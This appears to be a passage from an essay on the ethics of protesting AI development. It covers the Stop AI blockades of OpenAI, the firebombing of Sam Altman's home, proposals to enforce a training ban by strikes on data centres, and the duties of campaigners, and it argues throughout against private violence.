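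The protesters were open about what they did. One announced it through a bullhorn, and the three who later faced trial readily admitted it, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. The blockade was also non-violent. Locking the doors of an occupied building could be dangerous in a fire, but this was a Saturday and the offices were closed.

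It is much less clear that the blockade was a last resort, because the police had offered the protesters a legal way to protest a few feet away. Rawls did not require people to try every legal means first if past experience showed that more appeals would be useless. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that OpenAI lobbied against SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. But one vetoed bill doesn't show that politics is hopeless, and legislators have become much more interested since. Even Stop AI is now turning its attention to San Francisco's City Hall.

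The protesters differed in how they accepted punishment. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, stood trial, and the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness for the defence. The jury convicted her of four misdemeanours, but the judge dismissed the charge of interfering with business over free speech concerns. According to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*, she received 14 days in jail, of which she would serve seven. International Business Times UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) reports that before starting her sentence on 14 August, she said she was willing to go to jail to "sound the alarm". Reichstadter went to jail for returning to OpenAI in apparent breach of a court order. Sam Kirchner, the group's other co-founder, failed to appear at a court hearing.

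Reichstadter also claimed a "right of necessity" to stop an imminent threat. Courts generally accept this defence only if the danger is imminent, no legal alternative exists and the crime could prevent the harm. Someone who breaks a window to pull a child out of a fire can meet this standard. Chaining a closed office could not stop a training run, because the chips were elsewhere and the staff were at home. The blockade is easier to defend as a way of drawing attention to the danger, and Kaufmyn's willingness to go to jail made her sincerity hard to doubt.

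*Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026) describes a later protest, a two-hour occupation in Washington that ended with the removal of 13 students. Nobody has yet blockaded a laboratory long enough to delay a model. Protesters who did so would need a stronger justification, since they would be deciding for everyone without authorisation.

### Attacks and threats

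On 10 April 2026, someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate on fire. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and he pleaded not guilty. Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reports that he allegedly then went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit its glass doors with a chair and threatened to burn the building down. Nobody was hurt. Officials say he was carrying a document that discussed "our impending extinction" and threatened Altman.

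Sam Altman's home came under gunfire within three days of being firebombed, but the authorities attributed only the firebombing to hatred of AI, according to *After attacks on Sam Altman's home, experts see parallels* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *The AI Backlash Has Tech Executives Fearing for Their Lives* (Ellis, Elinson and Li, 2026), in the Wall Street Journal, describes several threats against staff at Anthropic and OpenAI. Someone allegedly threatened to skin the children of Anthropic employees.

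Campaign groups condemned the firebombing at once. PauseAI said the suspect had joined its public Discord server two years earlier and posted 34 messages, none of which explicitly called for violence. Stop AI said he had asked on its forum whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when somebody told him it would. In a statement published by Common Dreams, the group said it did not condone "any violence whatsoever".

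In November 2025 OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to shelter in place after callers told police that Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, had threatened to murder people at the company's offices. The next day Stop AI announced that he had assaulted a fellow member and that it feared he might get a weapon. The group was right to warn people, even though the news was bound to damage its reputation.

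Some people in Silicon Valley blamed AI's critics for inspiring the attempted firebombing, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who writes the newsletter AI Panic, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise young and anxious followers even if nobody calls for violence. Lubrano thought it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of campaign groups.

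Weiss-Blatt is probably right that a few listeners will react this way. If ten million people hear a warning and one in a million of them becomes violent, the speaker can expect ten attackers. But a true warning may still be worth giving, and the heads of the AI companies have given much the same warning. Even after the attack, Altman wrote that "fear and anxiety about AI is justified".

Campaigners can still address this danger by condemning violence whenever they describe the threat from AI, keeping executives' homes and children out of their protests, and reporting members who frighten them. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, thinks that non-violent organising gives people "something other than violence to do". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, expects it to become harder to convey how dire the situation is without encouraging threats, but he thinks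 the vast majority of prominent people who warn about extinction have handled this well.

### Why extreme danger doesn't justify private violence

Someone who believes that AI will probably kill everyone may think that almost any crime is justified if it might help. If killing one person had a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction, it would save 8,000 lives on average. The same calculation would justify killing a rival campaigner whose tactics seemed slightly unhelpful. Opponents of a slowdown could reason the same way. Marc Andreessen has called deaths caused by slowing AI a form of murder, and a follower who took him literally could justify attacking PauseAI. Any rule that permits violence to prevent an enormous harm permits it for everyone who sincerely expects such a harm, including people who are badly mistaken.

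One mistaken person is enough to do the damage. Suppose 1,000 people are frightened enough to consider violence, and each has a 0.1% chance of wrongly deciding that it is justified. The chance that at least one of them does is about 63%. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this problem "the unilateralist's curse". They propose that people in such a group defer to a shared decision instead of acting alone. A society already has its law as a way to make shared decisions about the use of force.

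Attacking an AI researcher is not self-defence either. You may use force against someone who is about to kill you if nothing less will stop them, but a researcher is not about to kill anyone. Killing her would be murder, and it would not remove the danger from AI, because her employer could replace her within months and other companies would continue even if hers closed.

In *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky distinguishes individual violence from a call for a law. He admits that a law also relies on force, but says that lawful force is meant to be "predictable, predicted, avoidable, and avoided". A company that knows the legal limit on training runs can avoid this force by staying below it, but an executive whom a stranger has decided to kill can't protect herself by following a rule.

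Some people also argue that violence would fail. *Rejecting Violence as an AI Safety Strategy* warns that damage to data centres could disrupt hospitals and emergency services, and that laboratories would probably keep anyone sympathetic to safety concerns, however peaceful, away from their leaders. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that non-violent campaigns to remove governments or end occupations between 1900 and 2006 succeeded about twice as often as violent ones.

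A reader of *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* doubted this kind of evidence because violent groups can frighten people out of criticising them, and few academics want to publish a paper showing that violence works. That criticism of the studies is reasonable, but the case against murdering researchers doesn't depend on them, since murder would still be wrong if it sometimes worked.

### Force between states

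A ban on large training runs would need police to enforce it, like any other law. Most people accept police enforcement within a country, but using force against a country that has not signed a treaty banning such runs is much more controversial.

Yudkowsky wrote *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023) for Time soon after the Future of Life Institute's open letter. He wanted a worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster of chips, he wrote, other countries should be "willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He ranked preventing extinction from AI above preventing a full nuclear exchange, and wanted nuclear powers to accept some risk of one.

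Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Eliezer Yudkowsky was asking people to fear a hypothetical danger more than the nuclear war his policy might cause. The headline is misleading, because he proposed accepting a risk of nuclear war, not starting one. Still, being willing to bomb a nuclear power's data centres puts billions of people at risk without their consent, which is also the complaint against AI developers.

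A commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* knew of no treaty that allowed force against a country outside it unless that country had attacked first. The commenter thought Israel was right to bomb Osirak, an Iraqi nuclear reactor, in 1981, but that the raid was illegal and therefore no precedent. The United Nations Security Council condemned the raid. But the Council can legally authorise force against any country that threatens peace, provided none of its five permanent members vetoes it. That rules out an authorised strike on the United States or China, which both hold vetoes and together have most of the large data centres.

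In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares kept the substance of the proposal but emphasised diplomacy more. The major powers would first explain to the country that its data centre made them fear for their lives. If it refused to stop, they would be prepared to destroy the data centre by sabotage, cyberattack or conventional strikes, even if the country had nuclear weapons.

As a rough test, suppose an airstrike on a data centre has a 2% chance of starting a nuclear war that kills five billion people. That is 100 million expected deaths, so the strike must lower the risk of extinction by more than 1.25 percentage points to save lives on average. If the intelligence about such data centres is right only half the time, the strike must lower the risk by more than 2.5 points when it is right. Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so for him a strike on a data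 centre close to producing it would easily meet that threshold. Someone who puts the entire risk from AI at 5% could hardly think that one data centre accounted for half of it. People can therefore support the treaty he wants without accepting his view on how to enforce it.

A strike on a data centre might also fail to stop AI research. After the Osirak raid, Saddam Hussein began a larger and more secret nuclear programme, and historians still argue about whether the raid brought an Iraqi bomb closer. A country that lost a data centre might similarly hide the next one underground.

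### If the campaigners are wrong

A successful campaign would also affect people who never agreed to it, including patients who might die waiting for a cure. Campaigners have done this kind of harm before. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany sped up the closure of its nuclear power stations, which environmentalists had demanded for decades. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the change caused about 1,100 additional deaths a year, mostly from air pollution, as coal plants replaced much of the lost electricity. Many of the campaigners would dispute that figure. They meant well, but that doesn't settle whether they had taken enough care.

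Clifford argued that a shipowner was wrong to suppress his doubts about whether his ship was safe. The same standard applies to people who campaign against building AI. A campaigner who asks for a pause should have considered the best arguments against it, including the number of people who may die during the pause, and should not avoid those arguments because they might weaken her commitment.

How much responsibility a campaigner bears for the results of a pause in AI research depends partly on how she campaigns. If she gives honest reasons and a legislature then votes for a pause, the legislators had a chance to reject her advice and share the responsibility. If she misleads them, she takes away that chance and bears more of the responsibility. Protesters who stopped the research by force would bear nearly all of it.

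A campaigner should also say what would change her mind, and support a law that can be revised if other people change their minds. Such a law could include a date by which legislators must renew the pause, exemptions for medical AI, and a published test that a safe system could pass. Stop AI demands a permanent ban, and Kirchner argued in 2025 that nobody can prove that something smarter than us will stay safe forever. He is right, but nobody can prove that about a vaccine or a government either. A campaigner who insists on that standard would keep the ban in place whatever safety researchers discovered, so she has to be willing to defend it to every patient whose life AI might have saved.
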